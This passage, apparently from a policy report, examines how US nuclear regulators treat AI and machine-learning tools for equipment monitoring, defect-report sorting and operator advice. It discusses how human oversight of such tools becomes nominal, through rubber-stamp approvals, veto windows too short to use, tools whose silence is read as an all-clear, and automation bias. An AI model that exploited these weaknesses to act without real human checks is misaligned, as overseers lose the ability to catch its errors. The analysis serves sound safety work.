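The staff were more worried about all the transmitters in a group drifting together. If the four in the example each read 9 too high, their differences from the average would not change, and the software would flag none of them. The method therefore limits how long a group can run before the plant calibrates at least one member. The staff also asked AMS to look for signs of such drift in past plant data.

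Calibrating transmitters less often would also weaken the justification for skipping another test. Many plants had stopped testing how quickly their transmitters respond, partly because they still calibrated them regularly, so under the draft each plant had to re-examine that justification. The approval covered only pressure-type sensors, and each plant still needed to change its technical specifications.

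According to AMS, the NRC has approved licence amendments for six reactors, and companies have applied for 11 more. AMS says that a typical large pressurized-water reactor with four coolant loops can avoid about 100 calibrations in each operating cycle. The method uses simple statistics, and transmitters suit it because they always produce a reading and have neighbours that measure the same thing. A neural network monitoring a single standby pump has neither advantage.

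Plants can also ask to control test intervals themselves. NRC inspection guidance refers to this arrangement as TSTF-425, the number of its industry template. The NRC approves the program once, through a licence amendment that moves many test intervals out of the technical specifications. The plant can then change these intervals under a Nuclear Energy Institute method, NEI 04-10, which requires a review of past test results, a risk calculation and approval by an expert panel. The calculated increase in core damage frequency must stay below 1 in a million per year for each change.

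That limit is easier to meet than the 75% requirement. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, and one pump's hidden failures account for 2% of it. Testing the pump yearly instead of quarterly quadruples that contribution, which adds 1.2 in a million per year and exceeds the limit. If the plant's calculation assumed that monitoring would catch one failure in eight, the increase would be 1 in a million. If the monitor caught half the failures, the increase would be only 0.4 in a million, even though the pump would be unavailable twice as often as it was with quarterly tests. This may be a reasonable trade because the pump matters little to total risk, but the result depends on a catch rate that the plant would struggle to measure.

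The program cannot change every interval, because Section 50.55a of the regulations requires plants to follow an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code that has its own schedule for testing pumps and valves. A July 2025 report for the NRC examined how sensors, physics models and machine learning could meet these requirements for safety-related components. According to Iyengar, the agency is also developing criteria for monitoring check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, as an alternative to quarterly tests.

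The NRC has also been reviewing a method for judging the condition of electrical cables. Its staff note in the review that no single monitoring technique suits every cable, and that plants must run tests to validate the one they choose. Plants that apply to use machine learning can expect similar requirements.

### Maintenance that the plant decides for itself

When neither the licence nor a code sets the maintenance schedule, the plant decides when to do the work under the Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65. The rule took effect in 1996 and covers both safety-related equipment and some non-safety equipment. The non-safety equipment includes anything that plants use to limit the effects of accidents, that appears in their emergency procedures, or whose failure could trip the reactor or disable a safety system.

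The rule does not prescribe a maintenance schedule. Most plants set performance targets, such as a maximum number of failures in a given period. If equipment misses its target, the plant must set goals for it and monitor it more closely. At least every 24 months, the plant must also review whether it strikes the right balance between preventing failures and taking equipment out of service for maintenance. This requirement gives plants a good reason to use predictive tools, because unnecessary maintenance keeps equipment out of service.

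Failure targets are slow to reveal a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a plant has ten pumps with the failure rate used above, and its target allows three failures in two years. It should expect about 1.8 failures in that time. If planners rely on a predictive model and postpone too much work, and the failure rate doubles, the expected number rises to 3.5. The plant would still have a 54% chance of meeting its target.

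Paragraph (a)(4) of the rule requires a plant to assess and manage the increase in risk before it carries out maintenance. Under NRC inspection guidance, this requirement still covers equipment that section 50.69 may exempt from the rule's other monitoring. But it applies to work that the plant is about to do. A plant must consider the risk of having a pump out of service before taking it apart, but has no equivalent duty under this paragraph when it accepts a recommendation to leave the pump alone. The change rule rarely covers that decision either, because postponing work is not a change to the plant.

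An alert also creates duties for the plant. If a tool detects wear in a safety-related pump, staff have a known problem that they must evaluate under their corrective action program. They have no such duty if the tool detects nothing, so an insensitive tool makes the plant's records look better, while an overly sensitive one creates work.

People at the May 2026 meeting asked about the agency's "regulatory hook" for monitoring non-safety systems, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). The summary says the NRC was preparing for applications that use monitoring to meet regulatory requirements, especially the required tests of pumps and valves. Those preparations do not address a tool that leads a planner to postpone work that no regulation required.

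An NRC report of February 2026 explores a more graduated approach. As Iyengar describes it, scrutiny would depend on the component's risk class under section 50.69, whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts, the consequences if it malfunctions or prompts a wrong action, and how well proven the technology is. Unlike the safety-related class, this scale would take some account of what a tool contributes to a decision, but it would still have to cover the tools that plants never submit.

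Centralized monitoring could make the question more important. TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, told the meeting that it hopes to eventually monitor nine units from one place. It could monitor all the valves continuously, and maintenance engineers would use the data to decide when to work on them. A single team would see far more failures than the staff of one plant and could learn from them faster, but an error in its model could affect all nine units.

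### A trial review with Argonne and Sandia

NRC staff have worked with two national laboratories to try out a review of machine-learning monitoring. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented the exercise in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* at the agency's September 2025 workshop. Argonne wrote a mock safety application for PRO-AID, its diagnostic system, and Sandia developed a framework for evaluating it.

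Argonne applied PRO-AID to a system that purifies liquid sodium at one of its test facilities. The system's cold trap cools the sodium until impurities crystallize and stay behind. Argonne calibrated the program's physics model of the system with training data and added prior estimates of how likely each fault was. The program used these estimates to rank possible faults in the components and sensors.

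Sandia's framework has two steps. The first is a checklist that grades the application from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability, to establish whether it is ready for review. On transparency, a "black box" scores 1 and a system that gives its users an accurate mental model scores 4. The second step, a safety evaluation, examines the same five subjects in more depth. For usability, this includes whether people could misread the output or trust it too much.

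The reviewers asked Argonne about much more than accuracy. They wanted to know how it had divided its data between training and testing, what happened when a sensor failed, how it chose the alarm threshold and prior probabilities, how staff would know when to recalibrate the model, and how the tool would fit into standard maintenance procedures. A poor fit with those procedures could cancel the benefit of a good model, because the calculation of test intervals depends as much on repairs as on detection.

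Vilim and colleagues concluded that the accuracy an AI system needs should follow from its effect on the safety of the whole system, but they left this as future work. The 75% figure is a simple example of such a requirement, and it would change with the test interval, the failure rate and the number of backup pumps. They also warned that the best-performing model might not make the safest system. A slightly less accurate model whose uncertainty estimates staff can check could be the better choice.

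The exercise had no real plant, licence or maintenance backlog, and the slides did not include a verdict on whether PRO-AID would pass. The team presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the NRC workshop agendas. Dennis had said that the final version would give reviewers options for evaluating various AI uses. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) reports a separate mock review of PRO-AID, in which AI agents played both the applicant and the NRC. The application cited rules on codes, quality assurance and cyber security, but not the Maintenance Rule, which would govern much of a plant's use of the tool.

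An OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project on real-time monitoring also found considerable interest in AI but continuing difficulty justifying it technically. Participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

### Sorting defect reports

Sorting defect reports raises the same problem, because a low rating is also a recommendation not to look closely. An engineer must review each report to decide whether it describes a functional failure, meaning that equipment could not do its job. These failures can be as subtle as a part running below full capacity, according to *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants* by the consultancy Jensen Hughes, which describes a neural network that classifies reports from their text.

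Vendors and consultants increasingly propose removing people from most of this work. The consultancy ScottMadden argues that the more important question is whether every report still needs to go to the screening committee. It expects the software to pass exceptions to people.

Nuclearn says its software automatically processed 87% of more than 38,000 reports. This figure measures how much work people no longer do, not how accurately the software sorted the reports. Assessing safety also requires an error rate, preferably one for serious reports only.

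Eighty-seven per cent of 38,000 reports is about 33,000. Suppose 1% of those, or 330, describe something serious, and the software wrongly downgrades 5% of the serious ones. About 17 serious reports would then go into the routine pile, yet if the software made no other mistakes, it would have sorted 99.95% of the reports correctly.

Suppose a technician reports that an emergency pump took slightly longer than usual to reach full speed, and the software wrongly files the report as routine. The repair joins a long queue. Nobody investigates the cause, so the same fault may remain in the pump's twin. The event does not count as a failure under the Maintenance Rule, so the pump seems to be meeting its target. Inspectors are less likely to see the report, because they often use ratings to choose what to read. If the plant later trains a new model on its own records, that model learns to classify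 slow starts as routine.

Other checks could still catch the problem. The technician may mention it to a supervisor, operators may notice it at the next test, and some plants require a senior operator to review any report on safety-related equipment, whatever the software recommends. Human committees also make mistakes, as at Davis-Besse. Software can compare a new report with decades of earlier ones and does not get tired, so it might well flag a third slow start that a committee had forgotten. A fair comparison would need error rates for both the software and the committees, measured on the same reports.

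Random spot checks are a weak safeguard against rare errors. If 17 serious reports lay among 33,000 routine ones, an auditor who re-read 1,000 reports at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 17. A plant would do better to have people read every report that mentions safety-related equipment, or to slip old reports with known answers into the queue and count how many the software gets wrong.

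## What separates advice from control

When Nuclearn's sorting software processes defect reports automatically, it files them without advising anyone. Other tools fill in a rating and wait for an engineer to click "accept". They count as advisory because nothing happens until a person acts. But if the engineer accepts every rating without reading it, each report ends up where the automatic version would have put it.

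An inspector can easily check whether a tool waits for a person, so this is a natural place for a rule to draw the line. It doesn't show whether the person could have done anything else. To find that out, suppose the tool's output is wrong, and add up the time the person needs to notice a problem, check other evidence and carry out a different action. The person has a real choice only if

notice + check + act ≤ time available

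where the time available runs from the moment the output appears until a different action would come too late.

Suppose water is leaking into a room that holds an emergency pump. Without an AI adviser, an operator needs 10 minutes to find the right valve on a drawing and 15 to have someone close it by hand, 25 minutes in total. If an adviser immediately identifies the right valve, the total falls to 15 minutes. If it identifies the wrong valve, one that can be shut from the control room, the operator shuts it, sees after 5 minutes that the water is still rising, and only then turns to the drawing, which brings the total to 30 minutes.

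| Time until the pump floods | No tool | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Saved | Saved | Saved |
| 28 minutes | Saved | Saved | Lost |
| 20 minutes | Lost | Saved | Lost |

The software and its wording are the same in all three rows. With 40 minutes, the tool is purely an adviser. With 28, it can only do harm, because the operator would have saved the pump without it. With 20, the tool's output determines the outcome, yet this is also where the case for having the tool is strongest. Control by a tool is therefore not a fault in itself, but it makes the tool's error rate matter much more.

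### Degrees of automation

Engineers who study automation have long treated the difference between advising and acting as one of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A diagnostic assistant that reads sensors might automate the first two almost fully, help with the third and leave the fourth to the operator.

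For the choice of action, they used a ten-step list that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978. In plainer words, its steps are:

1. The person gets no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
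8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person if its program calls for that.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

A tool that recommends sits at steps 2 to 4 and a tool that acts sits at step 5 or above, with no step in between. The list doesn't account for time or consequences, so the adviser in the flooded room is at step 4 whether the operator has 20 minutes or 40. Parasuraman and colleagues did not intend a tool's step to settle the matter. They judged a design mainly by its effect on the people using it, including their workload, situation awareness, tendency to stop checking and loss of skills, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking over part of it.

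The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 contains a shorter scale, which the agency calls notional:

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | The plant uses no AI |
| 1: Insight | A person, with a machine's assistance | Optimization, operational guidance or office work that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, with a machine's recommendations | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person vets and carries out |
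| 3: Operation | A machine, with a person supervising | Makes such decisions and conducts operations under human oversight |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on people |

The NRC, too, places recommending and acting at adjacent levels of a single scale, and it expects that higher levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". But the levels impose no legal duties, and the rules that decide whether a plant needs permission do not refer to them. The NRC's newer *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI.

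Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the machine a larger role and also brings in safety. A document assistant looks like Level 1, but it could miss a report and lead a planner to postpone a repair to an emergency pump. Someone then has to decide whether the tool "could affect" safety, a question engineers also disagree about under the change rule. Level 2 also assumes that a person vets each recommendation, which is often disputed.

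The scale leaves out conventional automation. A reactor protection system shuts the plant down without human involvement, but it follows limits engineers set in advance, so the NRC calls it automatic rather than autonomous. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

### The three-regulator paper

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, grades AI systems by their autonomy and by how much it would matter if they failed. A scale of autonomy alone would give the same grade to a tool that schedules lawn mowing and an equally autonomous tool that runs a reactor. The two axes form a square with four regions.

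Regions one and two cover AI whose failure would have little or no direct effect on safety or security. In region one the AI informs people, and in region two it mostly acts itself. Regions three and four are divided the same way, but cover AI whose failure could greatly affect safety or security. Region three might include a tool that helps to design or maintain safety systems, and region four might include an algorithm that controls or protects the reactor.

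The regulators separate regions three and four by whether people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region four, verification may be technically possible but not "within a reasonable time limit", so either the AI has to work or something more robust has to catch its failures. In region three, there is time to verify the output, but an unnoticed error could still do serious harm, so the plant needs a robust way of checking. The regulators add that one error could affect several reactors if they all use the same system.

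This comes close to the flooded-room test, but it fits awkwardly with the axis it is meant to explain. The horizontal axis runs from AI that informs to AI that acts, while the description of the regions depends on time. The two usually agree, but they conflict when an operator has only a minute to accept or reject an adviser's recommendation. The axis puts that adviser in region three, and the description puts it in region four. The description seems the better guide, since a human check is useful only if somebody can perform it.

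The paper also shows how a tool can look harmless on the second axis. In its example, an AI system reviews maintenance data for the turbine, which is outside the reactor's safety systems, and identifies work the plant can drop. With less maintenance, the turbine trips unnecessarily more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the safety systems have to respond more often than they should. An engineer who asked only what the software was connected to would miss this risk.

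The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, although the NRC still presents it on its website, under the agency's newer term "SI". It gives no numbers. The regulators say that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so their second axis ranks only the severity of a failure. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler equipment that limits what it can do. This works well for a controller, because a conventional circuit can block a dangerous valve movement, but it cannot stop an operator from believing mistaken advice.

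### Five hard cases

#### A tool that shows only one option

Suppose a transmission line can tolerate its current overload for 15 minutes. A program recommends lowering output at one power station and raising it at another. The operator can test an alternative in a separate study program in 4 minutes, and changing the generators' output takes 5 minutes. The recommendation is advice because the operator has time to test two other plans and still act.

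Without the study program, the operator can still follow a prewritten guide for this overload almost as quickly, if the control room has one. But if two other lines are out for repair and no guide covers the combination, the operator must either accept the tool's recommendation or cut load. Cutting load takes a minute or so and is always within the operator's authority, but it leaves customers without power, so an operator would need a strong reason to prefer it to a plausible plan.

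Showing the second-best plan and its cost would help. Three plans based on the same wrong meter reading would not.

#### A tool that acts unless someone vetoes it within 30 seconds

A program that acts unless an operator vetoes it in time is at step 6 on the ten-step list and Level 3 on the NRC's scale, so it is not even formally advisory. Vendors can still describe it as keeping a person in charge, but that is true only if the operator has time to evaluate the proposed action. If the program proposes to open a circuit breaker, an operator might need 10 seconds to read the message, 25 to look at the network display and 5 to press the button, or 40 seconds in total. If the program allows less time than that, the operator can veto the action only by objecting before checking it properly.

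Without the tool, the same operator would have had the full 15 minutes. The designer chose the 30-second limit even though the line didn't require it. A 10-minute window would have given the operator ample time to look and would still have relieved the overload. Some faults need a response in a fraction of a second, so protective relays rightly act on them without human approval.

Both the default and the length of the window matter. If an operator is on the telephone and does not answer, silence counts as consent and the action goes ahead, whereas under step 5 nothing would happen. Where delay is more dangerous than a wrong action, the veto is the better design. The default matters less if the operator can undo the action, for instance by closing the breaker again.

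#### A tool that ranks alarms

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. Suppose a program receives 300 alarms in 10 minutes and displays the 20 it ranks highest. It recommends no action, so it scores very low on the ten-step list for choosing actions. But in the four-function model it automates analysis heavily, and the operators will base all their choices on what it displays.

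The operators could not have ranked the alarms themselves, because reading 300 alarms at 3 seconds each takes 15 minutes. A learned ranking should therefore be compared with what control rooms have without it, which is alarm panels with fixed positions and priorities that engineers set in advance. Those priorities are cruder, but somebody has reviewed them and they do not change suddenly. A learned ranking could be much better on most days and still put the one alarm that matters far down the list in an accident unlike any in its training data.

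If an advisory AI ranks alarms wrongly, operators can recover as long as a short list of critical alarms always appears, whatever the ranking, and the old panels still work. If the plant removes the panels, nobody can find the misranked alarms in time.

#### A tool whose user approves hundreds of items a shift

Here the limit is the total workload, since a reviewer might have plenty of time for any single item. Suppose a reviewer has 6 working hours to approve 400 proposed ratings of defect reports, which leaves 54 seconds per report. If rating a report from scratch takes 10 minutes, the reviewer could have rated 36 in that time without the tool. Checking a proposed rating is quicker, but even at 2 minutes each the reviewer could check only 180.

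The arithmetic alone shows that 220 of these approvals cannot rest on a proper check, even without the research on how often people in such jobs accept wrong advice. A sensible reviewer will spend more time on some reports than others. If 350 reports get 10 seconds each, about 6 minutes remain for each of the other 50. That is enough to do the job well, provided they are the right 50. If the reviewer picks them by the software's own confidence score, that score determines which of the software's ratings a person examines closely.

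The plant's approval log would record 400 decisions by a qualified person whether the reviewer checked 180 reports or none.

#### A tool whose silence people read as an all-clear

When vibration software monitoring a pump raises no alert, nobody inspects the pump. This tool is the hardest of the five to place on any scale because it has given people nothing to approve or reject. There is also no output to start a time limit.

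What staff would do without advisory software depends on which of their own checks the plant has cut because of it. If technicians still walk past the pump every 12 hours, a fault that the software misses but a technician would notice stays hidden for about 6 hours on average. If the plant has reduced the rounds to one a week because the software monitors the pump, the average rises to three and a half days. The same software adds to the technicians' rounds in the first plant and replaces most of them in the second.

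The absence of an alarm can also mean that the software has stopped, as at FirstEnergy in 2003, or that it is running but cannot detect the fault. The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper bases a tool's classification partly on whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A tool that cannot change anything in the plant does well on the first criterion but may do badly on the other two.

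### When a reactor openly runs itself

Developers who want a machine to control a reactor have to tell the NRC. On 1 May 2026 the agency proposed new rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The reactors covered would produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and some might run in remote places with very small staffs.

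The NRC's proposed licensing framework for microreactors would allow remote and autonomous operation, and the agency is asking what further safeguards or guidance such operation needs, according to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. To qualify, an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The reactor could hold at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

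The proposed rule then sorts plants by whether the reactor needs operator action to stay within the dose limit, a test much like the one in the five cases but applied to people. A plant that needs no operator action is "operator-independent" and can use operators who hold a general licence, which the rule grants to anyone who meets its conditions. Other plants need individually licensed operators. An operator-independent plant could also write its own program for drug testing and fatigue.

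NRC staff treat the subject as unsettled. Slides from the NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) list remote and autonomous operation, and alternatives to the minimum staffing rules, among the new issues staff expect. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. That operator would depend on software to show which reactor needed attention, much like the control room with ranked alarms. The applicant would have to explain the arrangement before using it.

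In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), nine states and the District of Columbia objected that the proposal would let each applicant choose its own definitions, quality assurance program and design standards. Applicants could define "safety-related", so a developer would help decide which equipment gets the closest examination. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, says in *Part 57* that whether the rule matches scrutiny to risk will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation.

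An alarm adviser at an existing plant, by contrast, serves a reactor whose core typically holds 80 to 100 tons of uranium. If operators come to follow its advice routinely, it may shape the plant's response to a fault nearly as much as an autonomous controller would. The company could still have screened the adviser out under the change rule, without the NRC asking about its error rates or how much time operators have to check its advice.

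There are reasons to review a microreactor's controller more closely than a large plant's AI adviser. The large plant keeps its licensed operators and its automatic protection system, neither of which needs the adviser, while the microreactor may have nobody on site. Reviewers also have more to examine in a controller, because its design determines its every action. Still, the NRC would look closely at the controller, which has a strict limit on the harm it can do, and may never see the adviser at a plant where the possible harm is much larger.

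The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules, which cover issues such as drugs and fatigue, already apply to workers who direct certain operations and maintenance on site as well as to those who perform them. Part 57 would extend the rules to people who direct the work from a remote station, and would still exclude incidental duties when counting work hours. The analogy with software is imperfect because a supervisor, unlike an adviser, can expect people to comply. But the rules show that a regulator can distinguish directing work from making an occasional suggestion.

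### Features of a tool that only advises

A tool is advisory in practice when its users could handle a wrong output with the time, information and skill they actually have. Whether the law should use this test is a separate question. Five features matter most in judging whether a tool meets it, and a plant or grid company can check each of them.

The first is a tolerable default. If nobody responds, the equipment should stay in a state operators can accept for a while.

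The next consideration is whether the crew has time to catch a wrong recommendation, which needs to be measured under realistic conditions. Trainers can feed a wrong recommendation into a simulator without warning and record how long the crew takes to notice, check and recover. A tool that passes in quiet conditions may fail when several alarms are sounding, so the result applies only to the task and staffing level tested. For routine approvals, the equivalent measure compares the number of items per shift with the number the reviewer could properly check.

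People also need evidence that has not passed through the tool. The CNSC, ONR and NRC note that operators trust their instruments because the instruments are predictable and because comparing one with another usually exposes a fault. Operators can also memorize the logic circuits. A citation to a source document gives some of the same protection, but a second AI tool trained on the same data gives very little, and a summary with no sources gives none.

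People also need something to prompt them to check the AI's output. The three regulators suggest showing how uncertain the output is and sounding an alarm when the AI's performance becomes questionable. They warn that otherwise a person who sees the system work well for long enough may stop monitoring it and no longer be an effective backup. These prompts work only if the tool can detect its own doubtful cases, so a plant also needs occasional checks that do not rely on the tool to flag problems.

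The last feature is the plant's ability to work without the tool, which it can lose even if the software never changes. The rules proposed for microreactors would require individually licensed operators to perform their duties often enough to stay proficient. A plant could require the same of engineers who use a diagnostic assistant by having them diagnose some faults unaided each month and comparing the results. If the engineers can no longer do this, or the plant has cut the staff who used to, it can't realistically switch off the tool, even though a person must still sign off on every recommendation.

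## Automation bias and the human who approves

Makers of advisory tools for plants and control rooms usually say that a person reviews the output before anything happens. How much protection this gives depends on how often that person notices errors in the output. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, mainly with students, pilots and doctors, and have much less evidence about reactor and grid operators.

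### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume all is well when it reports nothing, instead of checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003 after their alarm software stalled. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence that contradicts it. For example, an engineer might take a healthy pump out of service because a program diagnosed a worn bearing, without looking at the vibration readings, which were normal.

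People make commission errors in different ways. Some never look at the other evidence, some look at it without taking it in, and some see the contradiction but trust the aid anyway. A display that puts the evidence next to the advice might help the first group but would do little for the last.

Complacency is a related problem in monitoring. A technician who stops reading the gauges because the automatic controls have worked for years is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. Automation bias occurs in the decision itself, though complacency often leads to omission errors.

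Relying on a good tool is not a bias. If a tool is right 98% of the time and an operator with no other evidence would be right 95% of the time, the operator should follow the tool, even though this will sometimes mean approving a mistake. A record of approved mistakes therefore doesn't prove bias, because the operator might have made the same mistakes alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology software, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person's first judgement was right and the software's wrong output overturned it.

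### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes eight sessions of about eight minutes in which each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when passing points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. For the aided group, on-screen messages announced these events and told the students what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told everyone that the gauges and map were always right. Out of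 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

The unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while the aided students missed 2.44 (41%). Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's detection rate as 65%, not the 59% implied by that average, but both figures are far below the unaided group's 97%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

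The aid still helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and unaided students to about 84. The 1999 abstract states that the unaided group did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of the full set.

Students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at 82% when it was about 94%. Overconfidence in the aid therefore does not explain these results. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

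Skitka then tested 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid, some that they must, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the second person nor the prompt made a measurable difference. Teaching students about these errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions.

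In a later experiment, 61 students read a scenario in which they supervised a nuclear reactor. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating, and the students knew how reliable each source was. When they could see both sources, they showed no overall preference for the computer. They tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially if waiting might release radioactivity. Skitka took this to mean that the students in the flight simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and discounting them. A preference for action is fairly safe when the action is a shutdown, but much less safe when a tool wrongly advises operators to stop an emergency pump.

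In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and argued that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with their argument about training, since her lessons reduced one kind of error by about a third and left the other unchanged.

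### Trials with control-room operators

Students who take part in experiments for course credit are a poor substitute for licensed operators. The NRC draws its data on operators mainly from a database of training scenarios, studies of novices, and controlled experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. It counts errors of commission as a key gap in the data. In the NRC's field, the term covers any wrong action, whether or not a computer prompted it.

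Researchers find it hard to get enough trained operators for experiments. For its Human Performance Test Facility, the NRC worked with the University of Central Florida and used college students as stand-ins, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*.

Most of the nuclear trials test whether a good aid helps. At Halden in 1991, operators in a full-scale simulator of a pressurized-water reactor diagnosed faults better when they used a rule-based diagnostic program from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes another trial, in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators used a program to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The program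 reduced their errors and decision time by 25% each.

Abbas and colleagues ran an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Some of the 47 participants had an AI panel that named the cause of a fault and recommended a control setting. They reported promising results, including lower perceived workload and better awareness of the plant's condition. But they treated the AI's recommendations as ideal and measured how far participants departed from them, so a participant who followed every recommendation without thinking would have scored very well on that measure.

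In one industrial experiment, *Shadow operator* (2023), researchers programmed the control software for an air separation plant, which splits air into oxygen and nitrogen, to make mistakes during three changes of load. Two operators had to take control from it as quickly as possible. They always took over at least 114 seconds after the software went wrong. Two people are too few for a reliable average, but the delay comes partly from the plant itself, where the effects of a bad decision take time to show even to an attentive operator.

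Grid operators have received less of this attention. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network, has organized competitions in which AI programs manage a simulated grid. The scores measure how well the programs perform alone, not whether a person would catch their mistakes. AI4REALNET, an EU research project that includes RTE, studies how people and AI can run power grids, railways and air traffic together. To measure automation bias, the project would have to mix wrong recommendations with right ones, as Skitka did, and test them on certified operators.

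### The Enbridge pipeline

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan. The control room in Edmonton, Canada, did not recognize the break for more than 17 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its report in 2012.

The line broke during a planned shutdown, when operators expected pressure to fall. The leak detection software, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, raised alarms. An analyst who specialized in the software attributed them to column separation, a gap of vapour that can form in a pipeline and upset the calculation, so staff restarted the line twice. The restarts released about 81% of the 843,000 gallons that escaped. After an earlier spill, Enbridge had adopted a rule that operators should stop the line if they could not resolve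 such a condition within 10 minutes, but both restarts lasted longer. The company learned of the spill from a worker at a local gas utility.

In the NTSB's account of the disaster, the software gave a valid warning and people explained it away. Staff gave more weight to the analyst's mistaken interpretation than to reliable signs of a leak, such as zero pressure in the pipe. The investigators also blamed poor training, weak teamwork and Enbridge's failure to repair known cracks. *Federated Fog Computing for Remote Industry 4.0 Applications* (2023), a paper on industrial computing, calls automation bias a major factor, which is a simpler explanation than the NTSB's.

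The case is still relevant to advisory AI because a tool that diagnoses alarms would do the analyst's job of explaining to busy operators, in fluent and expert terms, why an alarm was sounding. The Enbridge operators had the authority to stop the line, a rule that required them to do so, and evidence on their screens that contradicted the analyst's explanation. They accepted the explanation anyway because it was plausible and came from someone they considered better qualified.

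### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

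The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. The advice was right in about half of those trials. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The difference remained after adjustment for the cadets' greater skill at the task (77% correct answers in practice, against the public's 52%). The cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, so the experiment may have measured how people respond to any advice. It tested only commission errors.

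Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, and put it at about 45% in both groups. This is probably an overestimate. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 of those as rejections. That figure seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. Rejecting good advice can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

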